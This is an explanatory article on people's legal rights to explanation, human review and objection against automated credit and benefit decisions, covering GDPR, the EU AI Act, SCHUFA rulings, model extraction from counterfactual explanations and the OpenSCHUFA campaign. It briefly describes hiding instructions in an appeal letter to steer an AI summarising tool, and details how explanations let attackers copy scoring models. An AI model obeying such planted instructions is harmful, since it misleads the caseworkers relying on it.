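# Strategic Use of Explanation, Review and Objection Rights Against AI Decision Systems

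## Explanation, human review and objection: the rights and their strategic uses

Banks, benefit offices, tax authorities, employers and online platforms use statistical models to make decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, which claim looks suspicious or how much a house is worth for tax. These individuals (the decision subjects) have legal rights against whoever uses the system and answers for the result (the decision-maker). They can ask for the data and reasons behind a decision, and they can often demand that a human review it. They can also object to the use of their data or have errors corrected. In the European Union, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Credit applicants in the United States rely chiefly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, both from the 1970s.

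Legislators wrote these rights so that people could find out whether a decision was correct and get it corrected if it wasn't. Strategic use means using a right for some other advantage. For example, a competitor may want a copy of the model, or a debtor may want a true entry removed from their file. Some strategic use is abuse, but some does a lot of public good, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

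### A refused loan, from file to correction

Suppose that Marta, who lives in the EU, asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sorts a lender's data by origin. The applicant types in some of it, such as her age and the amount she wants. The lender already holds her transaction history, and it collects the rest elsewhere, for instance from court records. Each source can contain errors. The job she entered may be out of date, a transaction may be recorded twice, or a court judgment may belong to someone with the same name. Marta normally knows only what she typed, but Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of all her data, free of charge and usually within a month. She can request it from the bank and from the credit bureau, the company that collects payment histories and sells credit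 scores.

She also has a right to object under Article 21, but only where a company justifies its use of her data by its own legitimate interests or by a public task. Marta must give reasons based on her particular situation, and the company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Credit bureaus commonly rely on legitimate interests, so the right often applies to them. It does not apply to a bank that needs her data to conclude the contract she asked for.

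Next come the model, the score and the cut-off. The bank wants to know whether Marta will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Write *y* = 1 if she will and *y* = 0 if she won't. The model turns her recorded data, *x̃*, into an estimated probability of repayment, *p̂*(*x̃*), and the bank approves the loan if

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

where *τ* is the cut-off. Say that *τ* is 0.90 and Marta scores 0.87. She is out.

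In that formula, the record *x̃* can differ from her true data *x*, and the model *p̂* can differ from the true probability *p*. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore use two standards. A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the true probability for her true data would warrant, and normatively correct if it matches the actual outcome *y*, so that the bank lends to people who will repay. A decision can often meet one standard and fail the other. If 100 applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.87, refusing all of them is epistemically correct under the bank's cut-off, even though about 87 would have repaid. Marta's rights help her against a wrong record or a wrong model, but they give her little power to challenge the cut-off *τ*, which expresses how much risk the bank chooses to carry.

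Banks often buy the score from the bureau instead of computing it themselves. In 2023, the EU's top court held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* (known as SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau) that producing such a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One practical reason, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that the bureau is best placed to explain how the score was produced.

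When the bank collects Marta's data, the GDPR requires it to tell her that it makes decisions automatically, but it has to give its reasons for refusing her only if she asks. A US lender must tell applicants more without being asked. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, it must send an adverse-action notice and either give the specific main reasons for the refusal or state that the applicant can request them. If a credit report played a part, the lender must also name the bureau, give the score and the main factors that lowered it, and mention the rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute its contents.

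When Marta asks for an explanation, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In its 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as the procedure and principles actually applied, explained so that the person can see which of their data the company used and how. A formula alone is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does this by naming a change in the person's data that would have produced a different outcome, such as "with 4,000 euros less card debt, we would have approved the loan."

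The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the text given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" when a significant adverse decision about them rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one used for credit scoring. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for Austrian businesses, notes that Article 86 also covers a loan officer who decides with a score on the screen, whereas the GDPR right concerns solely automated decisions. The manual says the company should state how much weight each criterion carried and whether a human could correct the result.

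Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending regulation of July 2026 left the Act's general start date unchanged, and Article 86 is not among the provisions the regulation postponed. But the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the section that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and a right against high-risk systems has little to apply to before then. One could argue that the right already has effect, since Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

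A private company's system that is in service before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so Marta's bank might keep its present model outside the Act for years. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, reads this as excluding Article 86 wherever the GDPR explanation is available, while the Austrian manual treats the point as open. For a refusal in December 2026, Marta would do best to rely on the GDPR.

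Once Marta has the explanation, she can ask for a review. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives her the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and affect her significantly, so a bank can try to avoid it by involving an employee. The SCHUFA ruling partly limits this tactic, because the credit bureau's score can count as the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest must amount to more than human intervention. If an employee opens Marta's file, sees 0.87 and confirms the refusal, she has received human intervention but no answer to her objection. US federal credit law has no general counterpart to this right, so the lender decides whether to reconsider.

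Marta can also have her file corrected, and this ought to come first. Article 16 of the GDPR obliges the company to rectify inaccurate data without undue delay, and Marta can have use of the disputed entry restricted while the company checks it. In the United States, she would dispute the entry with the bureau, which must investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. This matters strategically because even a true entry must be deleted if nobody confirms it in time. Correcting the file doesn't undo the refusal in either system, so she has to apply again or continue her challenge.

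### Recourse and contestation

Marta can use the bank's sentence about her card debt for recourse or for contestation. Recourse is changing one's own data or conduct to get a better decision next time, without claiming that the first decision was wrong. Contestation is any formal challenge to a decision, whether a dispute, an objection, an appeal or a request for human review. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by *y*, which here is whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and changes both that fact and the decision, while one who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid all along.

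If Marta really owes the money, the explanation lets her know that she can pay off 4,000 euros and reapply. If she cleared the debt in March and the credit bureau missed it, she can use the same explanation to find the entry to dispute. She can also use it to game the system by moving the debt to her brother's card for a week, which changes what the system measures without changing what it is meant to predict. The bank cannot tell from her request which of these she has in mind, and she may not know yet herself.

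The counterfactual gives weaker grounds for a challenge than it seems to, though. Marta might reason that someone with slightly less debt is nearly identical to her and should get the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if this intuition is sound, the two different answers show only that the model errs somewhere among cases close to hers, and the error may be in the decision about the other person. The intuition is also sometimes wrong, since a lender may rightly approve an applicant of 18 and refuse an otherwise identical one of 17.

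They accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. These include a wrong entry whose correction changes the outcome, such as a namesake's court judgment without which Marta scores 0.93, and evidence the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job.

The remaining kind, predictive multiplicity, arises when equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would have approved her. Depending on whether her true data warrant approval or refusal, 70 or 30 of the models are wrong about her. The chance that the bank picked a wrong one is therefore at least 30 percent. Their proof assumes that her recorded data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

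This argument is theoretical, and it binds only a lender that holds to its own standards of who deserves a loan. A lender that doesn't care will change only if the law requires it. Their practical proposals also have a drawback that matters for any strategic use of these rights. They want applicants to be able to test for a wrong entry by querying the model with alternative inputs, which they call what-if access. Nothing would help Marta more, but the same is true for a person who wants to copy the model, which is presumably one reason they restrict access to a limited set of relevant inputs.

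### Five strategic uses

What people are after when they use these rights strategically falls into five kinds, which can overlap in a single campaign:

- Extracting information: a rival lender files applications for invented customers, collects an explanation with each refusal and trains a copy of the model on them.
- Fitting one's data to the rules: an applicant who learns that the score counts card debt on one day of the month pays it off the day before and borrows it back the day after.
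- Corrupting the record: a debtor disputes a genuine default, hoping that the bureau will fail to verify it in time and delete it.
- Filing in bulk for money or delay: a claims company lodges the same objection to thousands of tax valuations and earns a fee on each.
- Steering the reviewer: an appellant hides instructions in a letter of appeal for the AI tool that summarises appeals for the caseworker.

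Of these, only the corrupted record is false by definition. The applicant who times the card payment is not lying, and thousands of identical objections may be correct if the tax office made the same mistake in thousands of cases.

The five also differ in how openly people confront the decision-maker. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real disputes over AI systems, separates contestation, where people address an explicit demand to an identifiable institution, from algorithmic resistance, where they quietly work around the system. Gaming is mostly resistance, even when a formal request for an explanation made it possible. A false dispute is hard to catch because it looks exactly like contestation.

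### Four users, and motive against merit

The clearest case is a person who is right and also has a strategic motive. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the woman behind the Dun & Bradstreet ruling was refused a ten-euro phone contract, although the data the agency disclosed to her certified very good creditworthiness. She may well have been right, and her data would have looked no worse if she had also wanted compensation or simply to make trouble for the agency.

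Campaigners may not have been subject to a decision they want reversed. The public-interest groups that Pi and colleagues describe coordinate related cases, go to regulators and sue on behalf of whole groups, often over harms too diffuse for any single person to prove. For these groups, an explanation of one person's decision is a sample of how the system they want to change makes decisions.

Commercial intermediaries file on other people's behalf for a fee. How they charge matters more than the character of the firm, because a company that takes a share of what it wins has some reason to drop hopeless cases, while one paid a fixed sum per filing has none.

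Only the fraudster makes a claim knowing that it is false. The other three can also file in volume, be hostile or want money, and the decision-maker may receive the same template letter from all four.

The merit of a challenge does not depend on the motive behind it. Whether Marta's refusal was wrong depends on her data, the model and the cut-off, not on her reason for asking. An applicant with the best intentions can still be mistaken about the debt. BEUC holds that people are free to choose what they do with an explanation. As a consumer organisation, it would be expected to take this position, but on the question of merit it seems right.

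Courts can still consider motive when they decide whether a request abuses the right. Motive is also weak statistical evidence of how many claims in a batch are likely to be good. Suppose a fixed-fee firm files 1,000 objections and 200 of them are correct. If the tax office throws out the batch because of who sent it, 200 people are left paying the wrong tax. If it gives way on all 1,000 to avoid the work of reviewing them, it has accepted 800 bad claims and can expect more. The office can separate the good claims from the bad only by looking at individual cases, and a bulk filer can exploit the amount of work that takes.

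## Copying a model from the explanations it gives

A rival lender that wants the model behind Marta's refusal doesn't have to break into the bank's computers, because it can train a copy on the bank's answers. Computer scientists call this model extraction. The copier first draws up a set of applicants, real or invented, and submits them. It stores each applicant's data next to the bank's answer, then trains a model on these pairs, much as the bank once trained its own on past loans. Finally it puts new cases to both models and measures the fidelity of the copy:

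fidelity = cases on which copy and original give the same answer ÷ all cases tested

Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of cases in which a model correctly predicts whether the borrower will repay. A rival that wants to lend profitably needs accuracy, while someone who wants to predict the bank's answers needs fidelity, which includes copying the bank's mistakes. Fidelity can be misleadingly high when the bank gives most applicants the same answer. If it approves 90 percent of them, a model that approves everyone has 90 percent fidelity.

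### One refusal can give away the whole rule

Suppose the bank uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The only inputs are income, in thousands of euros, and tenure, in years with the same employer. The bank refuses an applicant with income 30 and tenure 10, and explains that the nearest case it would have accepted has income 34 and tenure 13.

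The decision boundary is the line that separates accepted cases from refused ones, and the shortest path from any point to a straight line meets it at a right angle. The step from the applicant to the counterfactual, (4, 3), therefore points straight across the boundary, which gives the copier the relative weights: 4 for income and 3 for tenure. The counterfactual itself lies on the boundary, so the cut-off is 4 × 34 + 3 × 13, and the copier has the complete rule:

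4 × income + 3 × tenure = 175

The refused applicant scored 150. The copier can now work out, without asking the bank, that someone who earns 28,000 euros needs 21 years of tenure to be approved. The bank's actual weights might be 0.4 and 0.3 with a cut-off of 17.5, but that rule produces the same decisions as the copy.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such counterfactual is enough, however many features the model has, if the bank measures "nearest" with a smooth distance such as straight-line distance. The copier must also know which measure the bank uses, because the right angle disappears if the bank counts a year of tenure as a bigger step than a thousand euros. The result covers logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring method that turns a linear total into a probability. It assumes that every feature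 is a number that can take any value, which excludes features such as occupation.

Banks are more likely to tell people to change one thing. If an applicant with tenure 10 is told "raise your income to 36.25", the copier learns that the point (36.25, 10) lies on the boundary, but infinitely many lines pass through that point. The copier needs a second applicant with a different tenure, since one with the same tenure would be told 36.25 again. An applicant with tenure 20 would be told "28.75", and only one line passes through both points. With *d* features, the copier needs *d* points that are independent in this sense. The algorithm by Otto and colleagues takes *d* + 1 requests, or 21 for a model with 20 features, because it uses the first to find out which feature the counterfactuals change.

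Yes-or-no answers reveal much less. The copier would first have to find out that, at the same tenure, the bank refuses an income of 30,000 euros and accepts one of 40,000. It could then locate the threshold to within about 10 euros by halving the gap with each of ten more applications. It would have to repeat this at another tenure, so it would need more than twenty applications to learn what it could learn from two explanations.

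### How the attack developed

The earliest of these attacks used gradients, explanations that list how much the score would move for a small change in each input. The gradient of the loan model above is (4, 3), so a single request reveals the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer. Under some conditions on the weights, the number of requests needed depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs.

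Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match both the predictions and the gradients of the originals. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient requests, compared with 1,000 requests when only predictions were available. For two much larger networks trained on photographs, gradients cut the number of requests needed only about tenfold. When the inputs were random noise, the digit copy reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient requests, but only 71 percent after 10,000 requests for predictions alone. These figures measure accuracy at classifying images and give little direct evidence about lending. Milli and colleagues called the explanation service hypothetical, and a bank doesn't send gradients to the people it refuses.

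Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, applied the attack to tables of personal data, using a kind of explanation that a refused applicant might actually get. They trained neural networks on three public datasets, then tried to copy them, receiving a counterfactual with every request. They trained each copy on both the original cases and the counterfactuals, treating the counterfactuals as ordinary applicants. The table gives the average fidelity over ten runs for a copier who knows the architecture of the original. The last column is for a copier who sees only decisions.

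| Dataset | What the model predicts | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars | 92% | 94% | 81% (8,059 requests) |
| COMPAS | Whether an offender will reoffend within two years | 91% | 93% | 71% (1,192 requests) |
| Default Credit | Whether a cardholder in Taiwan will default | 98% | 99% | 89% (4,948 requests) |

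The decisions-only copy in the last column is a weak baseline, though. Its accuracy on Adult Income was 76 percent, and about 76 percent of the people in that dataset earn 50,000 dollars or less, so it may have done little more than give everyone the more common answer. The same may be true on Default Credit, where its accuracy of 78 percent is close to the share of cardholders who paid. On COMPAS, its fidelity rose to 85 percent when the copier tried several architectures and kept the best. So the gap between the columns exaggerates what counterfactuals add, although a copy with fidelity above 90 percent after 250 requests is still good.

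The copier also needs some idea of what real applicants look like. When Aïvodji and colleagues gave it only the distribution of each individual feature, fidelity on Adult Income was still about 93 percent after 1,000 requests. When it drew cases from all possible values without knowing those distributions, fidelity was about 85 percent, not far above the decisions-only copy's.

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary applicants causes a further error. In the loan example, a learner that sees a refusal at (30, 10) and an acceptance at (34, 13) tends to draw the boundary halfway between them, through (32, 11.5), but the true boundary runs through the accepted point. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call this decision boundary shift. To correct it, they send the counterfactual back as a new request and ask for its own counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie about equally far from the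 boundary on opposite sides, so a boundary drawn halfway between them is in the right place. For a linear model, one such pair is enough to make an exact copy.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with three others on two artificial datasets, two credit datasets and one of Boston house prices, averaging 100 runs for each number of requests. Their copies agreed best with the original model when requests were few, and the differences between methods narrowed as requests increased. But the method only works if the bank tells accepted applicants what would have made it refuse them, which they concede is uncommon.

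Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, dropped that requirement, so only refused cases get a counterfactual, as in a real lending decision. For each counterfactual, their training method pushes the copy's estimated probability of acceptance up to about 0.5, the cut-off in their models, and no further, which keeps the copy's boundary close to the counterfactual. With 400 requests, this raised fidelity on realistic test cases from 91 to 94 percent on Adult Income, from 92 to 96 on COMPAS, from 89 to 99 on credit-card default and from 91 to 96 on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit lines.

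They also proved how fast the error can shrink. If the accepted region is convex (roughly, has no dents), its boundary is smooth and each counterfactual is the nearest possible one, then the expected share of disagreements after *n* requests is of the order of

*n*^(−2/(*d* − 1))

where *d* is the number of features. With 3 features, the copier halves the error by doubling the number of requests. With 11 features, halving it takes 32 times as many, and with 21 features 1,024 times as many.

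The theorem offers limited reassurance to a bank with a complicated model, because it counts disagreements over all conceivable applicants and holds only for very large *n*. Real applicants cluster in a small part of that space. HELOC has 23 features, and 400 requests were still enough for 96 percent. A linear model is much easier to copy, since one refusal with the nearest counterfactual is enough. If the bank would refuse 30 percent of all possible inputs, ten random requests have a 97 percent chance of including at least one refusal.

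Work from 2025 and 2026 extends exact copying to models that are not linear. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for copying decision trees, which sort cases by a series of thresholds, and random forests, which combine many trees. For example, suppose a tree uses two features that each run from 0 to 1. The copier submits the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and learns that the nearest case with a different answer is (0.5, 0.4). The tree must therefore have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The copier splits the space there and repeats the procedure in each part until no part contains a counterfactual, which means that all cases within a part get the same answer. The copier then knows that the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. On the datasets tested, this took orders of magnitude fewer requests than the earlier exact attack on trees.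 The number can still grow very quickly when a tree has many thresholds on many features.

However, the copier would need the bank to name the best counterfactual inside any region the copier picks. Applicants can't ask a bank, for example, which is the nearest applicant it would accept among all those who earn between 20,000 and 30,000 euros and have under five years of tenure.

*Cutpurse* (2026) studies extraction from models of tabular data without assuming that the copier can get counterfactuals. This is closer to many people's situation, since US adverse-action notices give the main factors in a decision, not a counterfactual. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK* (2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations, 13 of them for extraction. One, from their own earlier work, uses feature-importance scores to choose the next case to submit. It closely copied a logistic regression on breast-cancer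 data with 100 requests, but needed larger and more varied data for complex trees. Oksuz and colleagues also object that many attacks change the training method along with the explanation, so a better copy doesn't prove that the explanation helped. A fair test would repeat the same attack without the explanation. They conclude that no type of explanation is dangerous in every setting, and that the risk depends on the information it exposes, how the attacker obtains it and what the attacker already knows.

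### What explanations reveal about other people

Explanations can also leak personal data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If everyone in the training data had a certain illness, confirming that a person's record was used would reveal that they had it too. Training often pushes the decision boundary away from the records it uses, so a record with an unusually distant counterfactual is more likely to have been in the training data.

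The evidence that this works is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues report an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues that uses the distance to the counterfactual. On HELOC data, the attack ranked a random training record above a random outsider 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In several tests on Adult Income and diabetes data, it did little better than guessing. Even on HELOC, when the attacker set the threshold so that only 1 percent of outsiders were wrongly flagged, the attack caught 5 percent of the training records. Suppose the attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. The attack would correctly flag about 5 people and wrongly flag about 99. An attacker with a short list of likely candidates would do better.

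Marta cannot do this to a stranger by using her own rights, because she gets explanations only of decisions about herself. But her explanation can expose her own data if she posts her refusal letter online or hands it to a broker. Some explanations show how many points each input added to or took from the score. Suppose the loan model adds 4 points for every thousand euros of income above the average of €35,000 and subtracts 4 for every thousand below. A letter that lists −20 points for income then reveals an income of €30,000, even if Marta has blacked out the income itself. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues that does this for more complex models. The attacker submits its own inputs, learns how the points relate to the data, and then reconstructs a stranger's data from the stranger's explanation. Luo and colleagues tested the attack on explanation services from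 Google, Microsoft and IBM.

Some methods use a real customer as the counterfactual instead of calculating an artificial one. They find the most similar accepted applicant in the company's records and present that person's data as the example. Suppose the bank tells Marta it would have accepted a 52-year-old vet in her town with an income of 61,000 euros and no card debt. If the town has only one vet of that age, Marta now knows what the vet earns. Otto and colleagues cite work by Goethals and colleagues and by Berning and colleagues on this privacy problem, and on the loss of explanation quality if the company anonymises the record first.

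A bank that gave applicants real customer records as counterfactuals would expose those customers without making its model any harder to copy. When Dissanayake and Dutta used the nearest accepted record as the counterfactual on the HELOC dataset, 200 requests gave a copy with 96 percent fidelity, the same as with calculated counterfactuals.

### Who could collect enough explanations

In most of these experiments, the copier chooses what to submit and gets an exact answer every time. Marta gets only one explanation of one decision, and it need not contain a counterfactual. The bank might also round its figures. If it rounded the two answers in the worked example to 37 and 29, the copier would conclude that an applicant with no tenure needs an income of 45, when the true figure is 43.75. With more features, such errors can add up. The bank may also retrain its model before the last letter arrives.

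Paying customers are in a much better position to copy a model. Wang and colleagues assume a cloud service that sells predictions by the request, and a lender that buys scores from a credit bureau has similarly regular access. These customers get their answers under a contract, so narrowing Marta's right to an explanation would not stop them. Nor would it stop someone from copying a model through a public quotation form that returns a provisional decision for any figures entered. If the form returns only yes or no, the copier has to use the slower halving method, but can do so anonymously.

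Credit brokers see many decisions and can learn a good deal from them, even though the decisions concern real clients whose data they can't choose. Otto and colleagues work out which other decisions by a linear model a copier can predict from any given set, without finding the weights. If a bank's linear model accepts (40, 10) and refuses (30, 10), it must also refuse (20, 10), which lies further along the same line. A broker with 400 clients would see as many decisions as Dissanayake and Dutta's copier gets from its queries, but it would lack part of the input, because the bank adds transaction histories and bureau data that the broker never sees. The clients could obtain much of this data through the right of access and pass it on.

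A copier who invents applicants can choose the data that an applicant types in. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread its requests over many accounts, each of which looks like a normal user. This is easy on a website but hard at a bank, where every invented customer needs a credit file and an identity that passes the checks, and where the copier is committing fraud. Real people who repeatedly apply with altered figures also make false statements, and doing so can damage their credit scores.

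A simple linear model is the kind that ordinary applicants could copy. Such models matter in practice because, as Otto and colleagues note, banking and other highly regulated fields often restrict the use of nonlinear predictors. Copying one would take only twenty-one cooperating applicants, provided that the bank gives each of them a precise figure and they know all the data it used. They might also have an honest reason to do it. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could build a copy from crowdsourced information and test their chances on it before they apply formally, although a rival lender would want the same copy.

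All of these attacks were carried out in the laboratory, and the experiments on credit data target models that the researchers had trained themselves on public datasets. Oksuz and colleagues selected their 25 studies because each evaluates an attack, so their review would not include an incident at a real lender. The research shows that copying is feasible under its assumptions, but it does not establish whether anyone has copied a lender's model through legal requests. A successful copier might never be detected. Aïvodji and colleagues observe that a few hundred requests look much like normal use, and that the hidden marks some owners build into their models to prove theft don't help if the thief uses the copy only in-house.

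## Pooling access requests to reconstruct a hidden system

The extraction experiments took place in laboratories. The best-documented attempt outside the laboratory to reconstruct a credit score through lawful requests is OpenSCHUFA, a 2018 campaign that asked people in Germany to request their reports from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, and donate them. The campaign exposed faults in the scoring but did not recover the formula.

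Someone who requests a report to donate it is using the right of access strategically, because the aim is to learn how SCHUFA scores everyone. The request contains nothing false, and donors share only their own data.

### From single replies to a table

A credit bureau's reply to an access request contains the data it holds about one person and usually the scores it has calculated. Campaigners enter each reply as a row in a table, with a column for each kind of data and one for the score, then look for a rule that turns the data into the score.

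In the simplest case this takes few rows. Blasek (2025), in conference slides on credit scoring, gives logistic regression as an example of the recognised statistical methods that German law required of SCHUFA. If *p* is the score written as a probability, that method works as follows:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*s are the person's data and the *w*s are the hidden weights. Taking the logarithm on the left turns scores of 97.41 and 85.04 percent into 3.63 and 1.74, which are plain weighted sums. With *n* kinds of data there are *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 sufficiently different reports would determine them all. SCHUFA's older scores used about 100 criteria (Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). If each had a single weight, 101 complete reports would have been enough.

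OpenSCHUFA collected thousands of reports, but they were incomplete. SCHUFA gave people their stored data and their scores, but Blasek notes that it didn't say which data it used to calculate the scores or how it weighted them. If the reports omit a factor that affects the score, the estimated weights of any factors correlated with it will be wrong. Suppose a score adds 1 point for each year at the same address and 3 points for each year since the person opened their oldest bank account, but the reports leave out the account's age. If people have, on average, half a year more of account age for each extra year at an address, a year at an address will appear to be worth 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 points. Collecting more reports would not correct this error.

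Version changes cause a similar error. If half the scores in the table come from an old formula and half from its successor, the best-fitting rule is a blend of the two that the bureau never used.

People with a puzzlingly bad score have more reason to donate their data than people who are happy with theirs, so the share of bad scores in the table doesn't reliably indicate the share in the country. This self-selection is less of a problem for reconstructing the formula, because the bureau applies the same rule to donors and everyone else. But if no donor has ever been insolvent, the table can't be used to work out how much an insolvency lowers a score.

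The company that guards the formula also writes the replies. It can send one score or several, and on paper or as a file.

### What the donated reports revealed

SCHUFA had long refused to publish its formula. It argued publicly that people who knew the formula could manipulate their scores, and its legal argument was trade secrecy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted the trade-secret argument in 2014. According to Blasek, the ruling protected the formula, the weights and the way SCHUFA formed its comparison groups.

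The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions, started OpenSCHUFA in early 2018. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted about 30,000 requests to SCHUFA and just over 3,000 donated reports. *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019) explains why nine in ten people who requested a report dropped out. SCHUFA sent the free report by post after several weeks, and people then had to photograph and upload it. The organisers could not remind anyone because they had chosen not to collect email addresses, to keep donors anonymous.

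Journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, though the headline of Spiegel's article on its methods gives 2,800. They stressed that the sample was not representative.

The firmest finding was that a person's score could differ between versions of the SCHUFA score. SCHUFA had issued four versions since 1997, and its customers could keep using old ones. The reports listed several scores for the same person, and in one case versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 percent. Some people did worse under an older version and others under a newer one, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which version the bank bought. Suppose Marta scores 0.87 under version 2 and 0.92 under version 3. A bank with a cut-off of 0.90 would refuse her if it used version 2 and accept her if it used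 version 3, on the same day and with the same data. Missing columns and self-selection cannot explain such a gap, because it comes from comparing scores for the same person.

Other findings are weaker. Many donors had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that the scoring procedure was broken, but the reports can't establish that, because they don't show whether those donors went on to pay their bills, and people with unexplained poor scores had the most reason to take part. The foundation had better support for its complaint that SCHUFA gave scores to two decimal places even for the almost one quarter of donors on whom it held at most three data points.

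Older people, women and people who seldom moved tended to score better. The foundation conceded that its data could not show exactly how these factors affected the score, or whether SCHUFA counted them separately or in combination. The missing columns matter here because young people have short credit histories, so a score that ignores age can still put them at a disadvantage.

The organisers had planned to fill gaps in the sample by appealing to particular groups, but SCHUFA changed its replies before they could. Although the GDPR strengthened the right of access, people received much less information after it began to apply in May 2018, and the foundation could no longer use new donations. CJR reports that the missing information included the scores for different versions, which had been vital to Spiegel's analysis. CJR questioned whether SCHUFA was interpreting the law correctly. SCHUFA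 also forbade the journalists to quote or even summarise its lengthy answers to their questions.

### When SCHUFA has to explain a score

The legal position began to change when a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to tell her how it had calculated her score and to delete an entry she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It added that the lender had made the decision, so any duty to explain an automated decision did not fall on SCHUFA. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and she sued the authority.

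In her case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which couldn't explain the score, instead of the bureau, which could.

The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on the score. In a paper in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) complained that the test still had no general definition.

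*SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the tables that four people received in SCHUFA's replies in 2023. The tables listed the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, the corresponding probabilities, and a default risk for each type of data. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), one claimant's probabilities for the same bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent without any explanation. A Dresden appeal court ordered SCHUFA to disclose more.

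In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice partly set aside those judgments and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the court requires SCHUFA to explain a score only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. The person must prove that the score was decisive, but the bar is low. If SCHUFA passed on a score and an adverse decision followed soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score decided it. Where the right to an explanation exists, the 2023 tables do not satisfy it. How much detail SCHUFA must give is still undecided.

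The ruling makes it harder to repeat OpenSCHUFA. Anyone may still request a copy of their data, but only people who have suffered a setback can demand the reasoning, so a campaign that pooled explanations would collect them almost entirely from refused applicants. Hubrig (2026) criticises the rulings for this in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts").

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new German provision on scoring, has changed the legal position again. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*).

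### The published score of 2026

By then SCHUFA had voluntarily published a new score, which launched on 17 March 2026 and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA describes it as the sum of points for twelve criteria, which people can add up themselves, and says that individuals and companies now see the same number. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany* lists some of the criteria, including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account, time at the current address and recent enquiries about financial products. Having no defaults earns up to 264 points.

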